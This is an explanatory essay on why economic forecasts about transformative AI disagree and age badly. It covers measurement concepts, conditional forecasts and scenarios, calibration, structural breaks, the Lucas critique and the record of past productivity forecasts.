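# Economic forecasts about transformative AI: why they age badly and how to make them more reliable

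## What an economic forecast about AI claims and the ways it can be wrong

Economic forecasts about transformative AI estimate how much artificial intelligence will add to an economy's output and how it will affect work and wages. Academics, banks, international organisations and AI companies have published many of them since OpenAI launched ChatGPT in 2022, and the forecasts differ unusually widely, even for long-range economics. *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (AI Frontiers, 2026) puts the range for the coming decade at 0.1 to 30 percentage points of extra growth a year. The United States economy currently grows by about 2 percent a year.

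At the low end, Daron Acemoglu, an MIT economist who won the Nobel Prize in 2024, estimates that AI will raise productivity by at most 0.71 percent over ten years, or about 0.07 points a year. At the high end, GATE, a computer model from the research organisation Epoch AI, gives world growth of 30 percent a year by 2035. *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025) tabulates fourteen forecasts, of which twelve are below 3 points a year. The other two are Epoch's, at 30, and one of 18 by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, who worked out what would happen if machines could do all work within twenty years.

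People who build AI tend to fall in the upper group. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) quote Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, on growth of 10 to 15 percent a year, and the essayist Leopold Aschenbrenner on 30 percent or more. Moll and Imas, both economists, consider 4 to 5 percent a much more reasonable baseline for the next 10 to 15 years, though they decline to call that a forecast.

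Even the people who produced the top figure do not treat it as a plain prediction. Ege Erdil, GATE's lead author, has written that he does not expect US growth to average 30 percent over the next ten years. Potlogea and Ho (2025), who also worked on the model, write in *AI and explosive growth redux* that its default result of 23 percent growth in 2027 is extremely unlikely, and that the team built it for qualitative insight. The range therefore runs from an economist's considered estimate to the output of a model on its default settings.

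### What the numbers measure

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the value of everything an economy produces in a year. To avoid counting the flour again in the price of the bread, statisticians add up value added: what each industry sells, minus what it bought from others to make it. Labour productivity is output per hour worked. Total factor productivity (TFP) is the part of output growth that neither more labour nor more capital explains. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics, in *Office of Productivity and Technology*, gives the relation between the two, which in words is roughly:

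labour productivity growth ≈ TFP growth + (capital's share of income × growth in capital per hour worked) + (labour's share × improvement in the skills of the workforce)

A firm that buys its staff more machines can therefore raise labour productivity while TFP stays flat. The same forecast can also have different numbers depending on which measure it uses. In 2024, OECD economists estimated that AI would add 0.25 to 0.6 percentage points a year to American TFP growth, which they also expressed as 0.4 to 0.9 points of labour productivity growth. Acemoglu's 0.07 is a TFP figure, Goldman Sachs's 2023 figure of 1.5 points is for labour productivity, and Epoch's 30 percent is the growth of total world output. Anyone who puts these figures on one scale is comparing different quantities, as AI Frontiers partly acknowledges in a note to its chart.

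Transformative AI is AI that would change the economy as deeply as the Industrial Revolution did. According to Wladawsky-Berger (2025), the term caught on in policy circles because AI might have effects of that size without quite matching human minds. He reports that *A Research Agenda for the Economics of Transformative AI*, by Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal, defines it as AI that raises total factor productivity (TFP) growth to at least three to five times its historical average. If TFP normally grows by 1 percent a year, the threshold is 3 to 5 percent, and most of the fourteen forecasts in Cunningham's table fall below it, so they describe a useful technology of a familiar kind.

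### Levels and growth rates

Most people have poor intuition for compound growth, so Moll and Imas advise starting from the level, by asking how much richer the country will be in 15 years. The yearly growth rate follows from the answer. An economy that multiplies its output by M in n years grows at M^(1/n) − 1 a year. Doubling in 15 years therefore requires growth of 2^(1/15) − 1, or 4.7 percent, a year, and a tenfold rise requires 16.6 percent.

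| Growth per year | Output after 15 years | Output after 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.3 times today's | 1.8 times today's |
| 4.7% | 2 times | 4 times |
| 10% | 4.2 times | 17 times |
| 16.6% | 10 times | 100 times |
| 30% | 51 times | about 2,600 times |

The table slightly understates how long the economy would take to double at the fast rates, because growth is unlikely to jump from 2 percent to its new pace immediately. If growth stays at 2 percent for the first five years, the economy has to grow by 6.1 percent in each of the next ten to double within 15 years.

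A technology can also raise the level of output permanently while raising its growth rate only for a time. *Generative AI at the Crossroads* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2025) gives the light bulb as an example. Productivity grew faster while people were installing bulbs, and the effect on growth faded once everybody had them. A forecast of extra growth "over the next decade" could mean either a temporary or a permanent rise in the growth rate. In 2023 Martin Baily, Erik Brynjolfsson and Korinek included both in one projection: a one-off gain of 18 percent spread over ten years, plus one extra percentage point of growth every year indefinitely. Together these nearly double output in twenty years, compared with a rise of about a third in their baseline.

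It is easy to confuse totals with yearly rates, even in published work. AI Frontiers describes the gap between Acemoglu's and Korinek's figures as 25-fold, which is 18 divided by 0.71. But 0.71 percent is Acemoglu's total for ten years, while 18 percent is Korinek's figure for growth in a single year. On a yearly basis, the ratio is about 250. Even then, the two figures may not be comparable, because Acemoglu's measures TFP and Korinek's measures GDP.

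### Forecasts and scenarios

A point forecast is a single number. The Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, forecasts that AI will raise GDP by 1.5 percent by 2035. An interval forecast is a range with a probability attached, such as a 90 percent chance that the gain will be between 0.5 and 4 percent. Many published ranges look like interval forecasts but have no probability attached. The OECD's range of 0.25 to 0.6 covers the results of its main scenarios, so a reader cannot tell how likely the true value is to fall outside it.

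A conditional forecast estimates what will happen if a stated event occurs, while an unconditional forecast is a best guess that takes every possibility into account. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) collected both. The median unconditional forecast was 2.5 percent yearly GDP growth, and the experts' median was around 4 percent if AI advances rapidly. An unconditional forecast is the average of the conditional ones, weighted by the probability of each scenario. A hypothetical forecaster might give slow progress a 40 percent chance and expect 2 percent growth from it, give moderate progress 40 percent and expect 2.5, and give rapid progress 20 percent and expect 4. The unconditional forecast would then be 0.4 × 2 + 0.4 × 2.5 + 0.2 × 4 = 2.6 percent. Someone who sees only the 2.6 can't tell that the forecaster sees a 20 percent chance of rapid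 progress, with growth of 4 percent.

A forecast's conditions also get lost when headlines report it. Goldman Sachs's 1.5 points apply to the ten years after widespread adoption by businesses, and the bank noted that past productivity booms began roughly twenty years after the breakthrough, when about half of firms had adopted the technology. Applying the 1.5 points to the years 2026 to 2035 turns a conditional forecast into an unconditional one that the bank never made.

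A scenario is a coherent account of one possible future, with or without a probability. Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, a working paper from Anthropic's research institute, describe three for the United States, in which GDP in 2030 is 1.6, 8.3 or 32 percent higher than it would be without AI. They write that these "are not predictions, and we attach no probabilities to them". Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* reports that some economists who reviewed the draft felt the extreme case was better read as a thought experiment. In October 2026 Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark mentioned the extreme case's $44 trillion economy at a meeting in Bangkok, and The News International's *AI could boost US GDP to $44 trillion by 2030* (2026) presented the number as a forecast that AI could "nearly double" American output from $30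 trillion. An increase from $30 trillion to $44 trillion is 47 percent, and about $3.5 trillion of it would come without any AI.

Even with the label restored, growth in the extreme scenario can be correctly reported with three different figures. The economy grows by 15 percent in 2030 alone. GDP is 32 percent higher after six years, which averages 4.7 extra points a year. TFP, which excludes the contribution of added capital, gains 2.1 points a year according to the conversion in MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity*.

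### Three claims in one number

Karger and colleagues call forecasts of AI's economic effects "joint forecasts" because they combine a view of what AI systems will be able to do with a view of how the technology spreads. The first claim is about capability, meaning what AI can do whether or not anyone uses it for that. The second is about adoption, meaning how much firms and people use AI for the work it can do. A growth forecast adds a third claim, about how that use affects the output of the whole economy. In Michigan Public's *A new Anthropic model seeks to test how AI could impact the U.S. economy* (2026), Korinek argues that adoption matters because AI that can do amazing things has no economic impact if nobody uses it.

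In two well-known estimates the claims appear as separate factors, which the MIT Stone Center sets side by side. Acemoglu assumed that tasks making up 20 percent of GDP are exposed to AI (AI could do them, or speed them up considerably), that 23 percent of these are profitable to automate within ten years, and that AI cuts costs there by 27 percent. The French economists Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel put 60, 50 and 40 percent into the same formula. With a last factor for labour's share of value added, the ten-year gains in TFP are:

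- Acemoglu: 0.20 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.535 = 0.66 percent
- Aghion and Bunel: 0.60 × 0.50 × 0.40 × 0.57 = 6.8 percent

The results differ by a factor of ten, even though no single input differs by more than a factor of three, because moderate disagreements multiply when they all push the result in the same direction.

Errors in these claims can also cancel out. A forecaster who underestimates capability and overestimates adoption may forecast growth correctly for a few years without learning anything that helps with the next few. The forecast as a whole is also much less certain than each claim in it. If each of the three claims has an 80 percent chance of being right given that the earlier ones are right, the chance that all three are right is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51 percent.

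A forecast can still depend on a claim that it leaves out. GATE's output depends on which tasks AI can do, and Potlogea and Ho acknowledge the criticism that the model has no explicit account of how technology spreads through the economy. Leaving this out amounts to assuming that firms put capable AI to work with little delay beyond the time it takes to build the computers, and part of the 30 percent comes from that assumption.

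### Errors of degree and errors of kind

A forecast can fail in two ways that call for different remedies. In an error of degree, the forecaster identifies the right process but gets its size or date wrong. Suppose an analyst predicts that AI will take over routine bookkeeping and make accounting firms 10 percent more productive by 2030. AI does take over the bookkeeping, but the gain is only 3 percent, or it doesn't arrive until 2034.

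A forecaster makes an error of kind when the outcome falls outside the possibilities they considered. Suppose the same analyst gives a cautious range of 0 to 20 percent. Then the tax authority starts using AI to prepare everyone's accounts directly from bank records, and most clients stop needing an accounting firm. Widening the range to 0 to 40 percent would not have helped, because the analyst was forecasting how productive the firms would be, and the change was in how many people hired them.

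A fairly practical way to classify an error in a model's forecast is to check whether some setting of the inputs could have produced the actual outcome. If so, the error is one of degree; if someone would first have to add a new process to the model, it is one of kind. Erdil, Potlogea and colleagues (2025), in *GATE*, sort the weaknesses of their own model in much the same way. They list uncertain parameters, such as the amount of computing that full automation would take, separately from structural simplifications, and warn that trying many parameter values cannot fully make up for the simplifications. For instance, GATE has a fixed set of tasks, so no setting will make it generate new kinds of work for people, as earlier waves of automation did. Korinek and colleagues likewise leave rapid progress in robotics out of all three scenarios, and stop at 2030 largely for that reason.

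Under this test, the same event can also be a different kind of error for different forecasts. If AI invented new products that drove 15 percent growth in one year, a forecast that included automated research but set its speed too low would contain an error of degree. The Penn Wharton estimate does not account for new products, as its author Alex Arnon cautions, so its error would be one of kind.

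### Calibration and the Brier score

Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. If a calibrated forecaster gives a 20 percent chance to each of a hundred events, about twenty of them should happen. Calibration alone doesn't make a forecast useful. In a town where it rains on 30 percent of days, a forecaster who announces a 30 percent chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide whether to take an umbrella.

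The Brier score captures more. It is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A score of 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. The rain forecaster gets 0.21, and somebody who answers 50 percent to everything gets 0.25. Because the gap is squared, forecasters get their best expected score by stating the probability they believe. A person who believes p but states q expects a score of p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q², which is smallest when q equals p.

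A real wager supplies an example. In August 2026 the philosopher William MacAskill and two partners staked $60,000 against $240,000 from Moll and Andrew Ho, on the terms in *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026). MacAskill's side wins if US real GDP per head grows by at least 15 percent within a single year by the end of 2033. At those odds the bet breaks even at a probability of 60 / (60 + 240), or 20 percent, if one ignores interest and the chance that money matters less in a suddenly rich country. Compare a forecaster who says 20 percent with one who says 3 percent:

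- If no such year comes: (0.20 − 0)² = 0.04 against (0.03 − 0)² = 0.0009
- If one does: (0.20 − 1)² = 0.64 against (0.03 − 1)² = 0.94

The second forecaster gains a little if the likely outcome happens and loses a lot if it doesn't. But a single result can't show who was better calibrated, because events with a 3 percent chance sometimes happen.

Scoring has other limits. A conditional forecast can't be scored if its condition is never met, and neither can a scenario without a probability. A forecaster's average score may not reflect an error of kind, because nobody wrote the question that would have exposed it. Some claims about calibration are also arguments about evidence. For example, Potlogea and Ho say the most confident people on both sides are likely miscalibrated, such as those who put the chance that growth above 30 percent a year will be possible by the end of the century below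 1 percent or above 99 percent. Because that is a single event with a deadline in 2100, their claim depends on the economic reasoning behind it.

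## Why forecasts fail when the structure of the economy changes

A structural break is a lasting change in the averages or relationships that a forecast relies on. New technology, a war, a new law or a financial crisis can cause one. After a break, a forecaster who has had a good record for twenty years can miss in the same direction several years in a row.

The econometricians Michael Clements and David Hendry have spent decades studying which structural breaks make forecasts fail. In *Forecasting from Mis-specified Models in the Presence of Unanticipated Location Shifts* (2010), they call location shifts "the key culprit". A location shift is a change in the long-run average around which a quantity moves.

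*An Overview of Forecasting Facing Breaks* (Castle, Clements and Hendry, 2016) shows algebraically that faults other than a wrong long-run average do surprisingly little harm to a model's forecasts. Suppose growth depends on its long-run average plus ten influences, and a forecaster knows about only six of them. The other four push growth up in some years and down in others, with an average effect of zero. The forecasts are less precise than they could be, but about as accurate as the model's past fit would suggest. Even if all ten influences become stronger or weaker, the errors still average zero as long as the long-run average doesn't change. But if the forecaster has exactly the right model and only the long-run average changes, every forecast will be off in the same direction until the forecaster updates that average.

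### A worked example

Take a model in which productivity growth averages 1.5 percent a year and half of any gap from the average closes each year:

next year's growth = 1.5 + 0.5 × (this year's growth − 1.5)

The average then jumps to 3 percent, and growth immediately rises to that rate and stays there. A forecaster who enters 3 percent into the formula gets 1.5 + 0.5 × 1.5 = 2.25 percent for the next year. Applying the formula again gives about 1.9 percent for the year after. The next year, growth is 3 percent again, so the formula gives the same forecasts of 2.25 and 1.9 percent.

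| Year | Actual growth | Model, one year ahead | Model, two years ahead | Last year's value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5% | 1.5% | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| 2 (average jumps) | 3% | 1.5% | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| 3 | 3% | 2.25% | 1.5% | 3% |
| 4 | 3% | 2.25% | 1.9% | 3% |
| 5 | 3% | 2.25% | 1.9% | 3% |

The errors don't shrink as the years pass, because the formula treats every 3 percent year as a temporary departure from 1.5 percent. They are also larger for forecasts made further ahead: the five-year forecast is 1.55 percent, which misses nearly the whole shift. The last column shows a much cruder method, which repeats the latest figure and is right from the third year on.

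Most standard economic models have this pull towards an old average. The survey *Forecasting* (2020) includes among them vector autoregressions, which predict several quantities from their own recent values, and the general-equilibrium models popular with central banks. Britain's official forecaster, the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), has made the same error in the other direction. British productivity growth slowed after the 2008 financial crisis. *Improving Forecasting Accuracy at the OBR* (Castle, Hendry and Martinez, 2026) plots the office's productivity forecasts since 2010, which were persistently too high, as if productivity were about to return to its old trend.

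### What a robust forecast costs

Forecasters call the last-value rule a robust device, because an old average can't mislead someone who doesn't use it. The rule is expensive in calm times, though. If growth is pure noise around a fixed average, with variance σ², then a forecaster who knows the average makes errors with variance σ². A forecaster who repeats last year's figure is wrong by next year's noise minus last year's noise. The variances of two independent errors add up, so the total is 2σ², or double. (If growth is persistent the penalty is smaller, and in the worked example it is a third.)

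The last-value rule beats the outdated average only if the shift in growth is larger than σ. After a shift of d points, the outdated average has a mean squared error of σ² + d², compared with 2σ² for the last-value rule. If σ is 1.5 points and growth rises by 0.5 points, the error is 2.5 for the outdated average and 4.5 for the last-value rule. Averaging the latest four years is a compromise. Once the shift is four years old, this method has an error of 1.25σ², or 2.8, and beats the outdated average for any shift above 0.75 points.

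Martinez, Castle and Hendry (2022), in *Smooth robust multi-horizon forecasts*, recommend this kind of smoothing. In a test on British productivity up to early 2020, their smoothed rule clearly beat the OBR at horizons beyond about five quarters. With data up to 2025, it did better only beyond about ten quarters. The rule's inventors made the comparison themselves, but one would expect the rule to help at long horizons, where the pull towards an old trend is strongest.

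Correcting a model is often better than discarding it. A forecaster can add the model's latest error to its next forecast, which in the worked example turns 2.25 into 2.25 + 0.75 = 3 percent. Castle, Clements and Hendry tested such corrections on British GDP growth from 2008 to mid-2011. A simple model based on past growth and the last-value rule both had a typical error of 1.6 points, and correcting the model cut its error to 1.0. For unemployment from 2009 to 2014, where the average had not shifted, corrections made the forecasts worse. The tests are small, covering 14 quarters and six years respectively, but the results match the theory fairly well.

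None of these devices predicts a break. In the table, the last-value rule misses the jump in year 2 just as badly as the model does. The same economists argue that a break can be forecast only if it is predictable and the relevant information exists, arrives in time and is already in the model. They separate information about an economy's normal forces from information about "break drivers", such as new legislation. For AI, the break drivers would include what the systems can do and how quickly firms adopt them, neither of which is in the past growth figures.

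### Why breaks are hard to see

Productivity growth varies so much from year to year that a break in its trend can go unnoticed for a long time. In the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Private Nonfarm Business Sector* series, US labour productivity growth from 1988 to 2024 averages 2.0 percent a year, with a standard deviation of 1.45 percentage points. In an older table, *Changes in productivity and related data, business and nonfarm business sectors, 1948-2000*, the standard deviation is about 1.6 points.

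Suppose AI raises average growth by δ points. The average of n years has a standard error of σ/√n, so the rise stands two standard errors clear of a known old average when

n = (2σ/δ)²

With σ at 1.5, a rise of 0.1 points, the bottom of the published range, would take 900 years to detect. A rise of 0.5 points would take 36 years, a rise of 1 point nine years, and a rise of 2 points two to three years. A rise of 5 points would show in the first year. Productivity statistics can therefore quickly show that a forecast of explosive growth is wrong, but they can hardly ever show which of two modest forecasts is right.

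Even these figures are optimistic. After 36 years, there is still an even chance that random variation will keep the measured rise below two standard errors. The figures also assume that forecasters know the old average exactly, which they don't. If they estimate it from 37 years of data, the time needed to detect a 0.5-point rise increases from 36 years to more than 1,300.

Whether recent productivity growth looks unusually fast depends on the period it is compared with. In the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm Business Sector* series, productivity grew by 2.1, 2.9 and 2.3 percent in 2023, 2024 and 2025, an average of 2.4 percent. That is half a standard error above the 2.0 percent average since 1988, but 1.6 standard errors above the average of about 1 percent from 2011 to 2019. Including 2022, when productivity fell by 1.5 percent, removes most of the gap with 2011 to 2019.

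Better statistics help a little. The San Francisco Fed's *Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?* (2026) uses a model that assumes the economy switches between a high-growth and a low-growth state, and calculates the probability of each. At the end of 2025, the probability of the high-growth state was 57 percent based on labour productivity and 21 percent based on TFP. With data only up to 1997, the model couldn't clearly identify the 1990s boom either, even using today's corrected figures. Kishor notes in *Can Professional Forecasters See Productivity Revolutions Coming?* that forecasters at the time missed that boom partly because the first published figures were far too low. The Fed's model also has only two states, both drawn from the past 70 years or so, so it would be a poor guide to an unprecedented kind of growth.

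Forecasters can detect a structural break without knowing what caused it. Çakır Melek and Miller (2026), in *A New U.S. Productivity Chapter?*, find that US productivity is notably above its pre-pandemic trend, but that a small set of industries accounts for most of the gain and differences in AI adoption explain little of it.

### When people react

In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas gave a reason why relationships in economic data tend to break when someone relies on them. People take current policy into account when they make decisions, so a relationship estimated under one policy may not hold under another. In the usual example, unemployment had for years been lower when inflation was higher, and governments hoped to reduce unemployment by accepting more inflation. But once workers and firms expected higher inflation, they built it into wages and prices, and the gain in jobs faded.

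In Britain's 2008 recession, a policy response changed the usual relation between output and unemployment. When output fell by 2 percent in the early 1990s, unemployment rose from 7 to 10 percent. In 2008–09 output fell by 6 percent, yet unemployment rose only from 5.5 to 8 percent. Castle, Clements and Hendry attribute this to the Bank of England, which cut its interest rate to 0.5 percent and bought bonds on a huge scale. A model that predicted unemployment from output growth alone forecast far too large a rise. A model based on the gap between real interest rates and real growth did much better, because its inputs already reflected the bank's response. Forecasting is therefore still possible under the Lucas critique, but the critique favours models that include the policy response.

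A new technology changes behaviour in much the same way. For example, Acemoglu's estimate of the share of exposed tasks that are profitable to automate depends on the cost of AI and how firms organise work. If AI becomes much cheaper, firms may rearrange whole jobs around it, and a share estimated under the old arrangement will no longer apply.

People also react to forecasts. When the OBR predicts that the British government will break its own borrowing rules, the finance minister usually changes the budget and prevents the breach. The forecast then looks wrong even if it was right about what would have happened without the change. Labour markets could behave similarly. Suppose AI would leave 30 percent of translators unemployed if nobody expected it, but each percentage point of forecast unemployment persuades enough translators to change careers to lower the actual rate by half a point.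 A published forecast of 30 percent would then lead to 15 percent unemployment. Only a forecast of 20 percent would come true, since 30 − 0.5 × 20 = 20, and to find it the forecaster has to know how strongly people will respond.

Optimistic forecasts can partly fulfil themselves. The San Francisco Fed suggests that firms are investing heavily in AI because they expect a productivity boom. The new equipment raises labour productivity but not total factor productivity, which may be why labour productivity gives the stronger signal.

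### Risk and uncertainty

The calculations above assume that the forecaster at least knows what could happen. In *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit* (1921), the American economist Frank Knight separated risk, where people know the probabilities or can work them out from many similar cases, from uncertainty, where they can do neither. A fire insurer that covers a hundred thousand similar houses faces risk, while a person starting a new kind of business faces uncertainty.

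Structural breaks push forecasters from risk towards uncertainty. Hendry (2017), in *Imperfect Knowledge, Unpredictability and the Failures of Modern Macroeconomics*, points out that the theorems behind standard forecasting, such as the one showing that conditional averages are unbiased predictions, hold only if probabilities stay the same. Clements and Hendry accept that some events can't be known beforehand, but add that whether a change counts as a break depends on the model as well as the world. If a model already contains a term for the change, its parameters stay constant when the change comes. In the worked example, no single average fits the years both before and after the jump, and the forecaster's mistake was to leave out the possibility that the average could move. If the model had included a range of possible new averages, the error would have been only in how far the average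 moved.

Many forecasters reply that people can always state a probability, and that they have to act on one whether or not they write it down. MacAskill and Moll agreed on odds for explosive growth. But those odds reflect what both sides would accept, not a long record of similar cases like the one an insurer uses to set premiums. Without such a record, people planning under deep uncertainty look for choices that don't depend heavily on any one probability.

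### The case for the steady trend

Some economists think the best forecast is that growth will hardly change. The Stanford economist Charles Jones makes this case in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), though he doesn't fully accept it. US income per person has grown by roughly 2 percent a year for 150 years. Electricity, the combustion engine, antibiotics, computers and the internet all arrived in that time, and none seems to have changed the long-run rate. A desktop computer now has 100 million times the computing power available in the 1970s. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) remarks that someone told in 1970 that this would happen might well have expected an unrecognisable economy.

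This is strong evidence against assuming that an impressive technology must speed up growth. Jones raises the possibility that great inventions kept growth from slowing down. If so, a 2 percent baseline already assumes a steady supply of new great inventions, and a forecaster who adds AI's contribution to it may count part of that contribution twice.

The trend is less steady over ten years, the period that most AI forecasts cover. In the Bureau of Labor Statistics series, average productivity growth over ten years ranges from 1.3 percent (2009 to 2019) to 3.0 percent (1995 to 2005). A forecast of 2 percent for 1995 to 2005 would have been too low by one percentage point a year, which is more than the OECD expects AI to add. Most of the modest AI forecasts are compatible with the steady-trend view, because effects of that size would fall within the ordinary variation between decades.

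The historical record is more informative as evidence against explosive growth, but it is also short. Jones's slides list five major technologies that did not raise the growth trend. Laplace's rule of succession, a simple way to estimate the chance of something that has never happened in n tries, gives 1/(n + 2), or about a 14 percent chance that the sixth will raise it. That is low but not negligible, and it assumes that AI is the same sort of thing as the other five. In Asterisk's *The Great Inflection?*, a debate about explosive growth, one side points to a longer period, in which growth sped up greatly at the Industrial Revolution and probably also when people took up farming. Two accelerations in 10,000 years make a third unlikely in any given decade, but they show that the long-run growth rate can change.

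### What would have to be different about AI

Jones explains the steady trend with weak links. Production takes many tasks that can't easily replace one another, so the slowest ones hold back the rest. Computers can do calculations almost instantly, but people still have to decide what to calculate. How tightly the slow tasks bind depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ in the formula below, which measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. If tasks that account for a share s of the economy become free and unlimited, and the supply of everything else stays the same, output is multiplied by

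(1 − s)^(−σ/(1 − σ))

Jones calculates that automating all cognitive work, about half of the economy's inputs, would raise GDP by 19 percent. An elasticity of substitution between tasks of 0.2 reproduces his figure. Spread over twenty years, the gain is about 0.9 percentage points of growth a year, which would take around eleven years to show up clearly in the productivity data. With the same elasticity, automating 90 percent of the economy would raise output by 78 percent, and automating 99 percent would roughly triple it. Output grows without limit only as the last tasks are automated. With an elasticity of 0.5, automating half the economy would double output.

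So for the trend to fail badly, AI and robots would have to take over nearly all the tasks that earlier machines left to people, or the remaining tasks would have to matter less than Jones thinks. The pace of automation matters too. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, estimate that 87 percent of American TFP growth since 1950 would have vanished if firms had stopped automating new tasks that year. On this account, steady growth comes from automation at a steady pace, and a much faster pace would break the trend. The estimate is shaky, because they used ChatGPT to work out which tasks firms had automated and when, a step they call "heroic". In their model, growth is only 2.5 percent by 2075 if AI continues the historical pattern, but it explodes around 2060 if the whole economy starts to behave like the computer industry.

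AI would also differ from electricity if it could do research. Baily and colleagues consider its effect on innovation a crucial open question, because an invention that speeds up further inventions can raise growth for much longer than one that doesn't, such as the light bulb. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) add that an AI workforce could expand as fast as people can build it, whereas a human workforce takes decades to grow. More AI workers would produce more ideas and more output, which would pay for still more AI workers. They considered nine objections, including regulation and production bottlenecks, and concluded that none decisively rules out growth ten times faster than today's.

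The two camps disagree mostly about the tasks that remain to be automated. According to Potlogea and Ho, growth in GATE can pass 20 percent a year with 30 percent of tasks automated, while in Jones's model automating half the economy raises output by 19 percent in total. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) objects that Jones assumes a fixed set of necessary tasks and extends a century-long pattern in which the last ones take longest to automate. The blog's author expects growth of at least 30 percent by 2040, compared with 13 percent in Jones's fastest scenario. The century of data comes from machines that each did a narrow range of things, so it can't show how long the last tasks would take to automate with a technology that learns new ones.

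## How past forecasts of growth, productivity and job losses have scored

Every quarter, the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia asks a few dozen economists at banks, consultancies and universities to forecast the American economy for its Survey of Professional Forecasters. Since the early 1990s, the bank has also asked them how fast labour productivity will grow, on average, over the next ten years. Kishor compares the median answers with actual growth. The table also includes one forecast from the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which prepares budget projections for the US Congress.

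| Forecast | Expected growth per year | Growth in the following ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Survey, 1992 to 1998 | 1.5% | 2.1 to 2.7% |
| CBO, January 1997 | 1.15% | 2.1 to 2.7% |
| Survey, 2004 | 2.5% | 1.3% |
| Survey, 2023 | 1.3% | 2.4% in the first three years |
| Survey, early 2026 | 1.8% | not yet known |

The survey's forecasts of productivity growth were too low by 0.6 to 1.2 percentage points a year in the 1990s and too high by 1.2 points after 2004. If productivity grows by 2.7 percent a year for ten years instead of the expected 1.5, output per hour ends up 12 percent higher than forecast. After 2004 it ended up 11 percent lower. The yearly errors are about as large as the whole effect that OECD economists expect from AI.

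These are all errors of degree. American productivity grew by 2.8 percent a year between 1947 and 1973 and at roughly half that pace over the next two decades, so forecasters had seen both fast and slow growth before.

Kishor finds that forecasters follow the recent past closely and miss the turning points. Their forecasts stayed near 1.5 percent until 2000, several years into the internet boom, and reached 2.5 percent just as it was ending. Following the recent past works well when a new average lasts much longer than the forecast period, but this boom lasted about ten years, no longer than the forecast period. A constant forecast of 2 percent would have missed by 0.1 to 0.7 points in the 1990s and by 0.7 points after 2004, roughly half the forecasters' error. The comparison is slightly unfair, because 2 percent is the average for the whole period since 1988, which nobody knew in 1992.

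More than thirty years of surveys also provide few independent tests of ten-year forecasts, because the forecast periods overlap. The forecasts from 1995 and 1996, for example, share nine of their ten years. Only three ten-year periods fit between 1992 and today without overlapping.

In February 2023, the first survey after the launch of ChatGPT, the forecasters lowered their ten-year growth forecast to 1.3 percent, but they began raising it a year later. The Philadelphia Fed's *First Quarter 2026 Survey of Professional Forecasters* (2026) gives 1.8 percent, up from 1.6 a year earlier. Growth averaged 2.4 percent from 2023 to 2025, so the 2023 forecast looks too low so far. But the gap of 1.1 points could still be due to chance, because with the usual variation between years, a three-year average has a standard error of about 0.8 points.

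The 2026 panel left its ten-year forecast for GDP growth at 2.1 percent while raising the one for productivity. Output growth is roughly productivity growth plus growth in hours worked, so the panel seems to expect slightly more output from each hour and slightly fewer hours. (The two figures are separate medians, which makes this a loose inference.)

Kishor also checked whether the forecasters' productivity figures fit their other answers. In standard theory, faster productivity growth makes investment more profitable, which raises inflation-adjusted interest rates. But before 2010, the panel's forecasts of productivity growth and these rates tended to move in opposite directions, with a correlation of −0.54. Since 2011 the correlation has been 0.61. So for roughly the first twenty years, the panel probably didn't base its long-run productivity forecasts on a worked-out model of the economy.

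### Forecasts made from faulty data

Part of the forecast error in the 1990s came from the data. In February 1997 the Bureau of Labor Statistics reported that productivity had grown by 0.8 percent in 1996 and by an average of 0.7 percent a year over the previous ten years. A forecast of 1.5 percent was optimistic compared with those figures.

*A Retrospective Look at the U.S. Productivity Growth Resurgence* (Jorgenson, Ho and Stiroh, 2007) traces the revisions to the 1996 figure. Within a year the bureau had raised it to 1.9 percent, because a new survey showed that people had worked fewer hours than it thought and because it had underestimated output. By 2007 the figure was 2.7 percent. One change in between was that in 1999 statisticians began to count the software firms bought as investment, which raised measured output. Before then, they had subtracted it from a firm's output, as they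 do with a bakery's flour. The first ten estimates of 1996 growth have a standard deviation of 0.58 percentage points, which Jorgenson and colleagues say is typical of other years too.

Even with correct data, the forecasts would still have been too low. In the revised figures that Jorgenson and colleagues use, productivity grew by 1.49 percent a year from 1973 to 1995. A forecaster who had those figures in 1996 and extended the trend would have predicted 1.5 percent, as the survey did. (Their series covers slightly more of the economy than the bureau's, but the difference is small for this purpose.) Better data might have raised the CBO's forecast from 1.15 percent to about 1.5, but most of its error would have remained. The main benefit of better data would have been to help forecasters recognise the boom sooner once it had begun.

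By January 2001 the Congressional Budget Office had raised its ten-year forecast of annual productivity growth to 2.7 percent. Between 1997 and 2001, its projection for the 2007 federal budget went from a deficit of $278 billion to a surplus of $573 billion, largely because it expected faster growth. The actual 2007 deficit was about $160 billion, after tax cuts, a recession and two wars, which productivity forecasts don't cover.

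Revisions still affect the debate. With data up to mid-2024, CEPR, a Washington think tank, put productivity growth since late 2019 at 1.6 percent a year, up from 1.1 percent in the decade before. It argued that the speed-up would look much clearer once that year's revisions were included.

### How economists judged the computer

Economists who measured the effect of computers directly also had trouble. In 1994 Stephen Oliner and Daniel Sichel estimated that computers had contributed 0.21 percentage points of the 2.27 percent yearly growth in output between 1980 and 1992. Computers then made up less than 1 percent of everything that went into production, so a small effect was unsurprising. Six years later Oliner and Sichel attributed nearly 60 percent of the productivity growth of 1996 to 1999 to making and using information technology. In the meantime its price had fallen much faster and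 firms had invested heavily in it.

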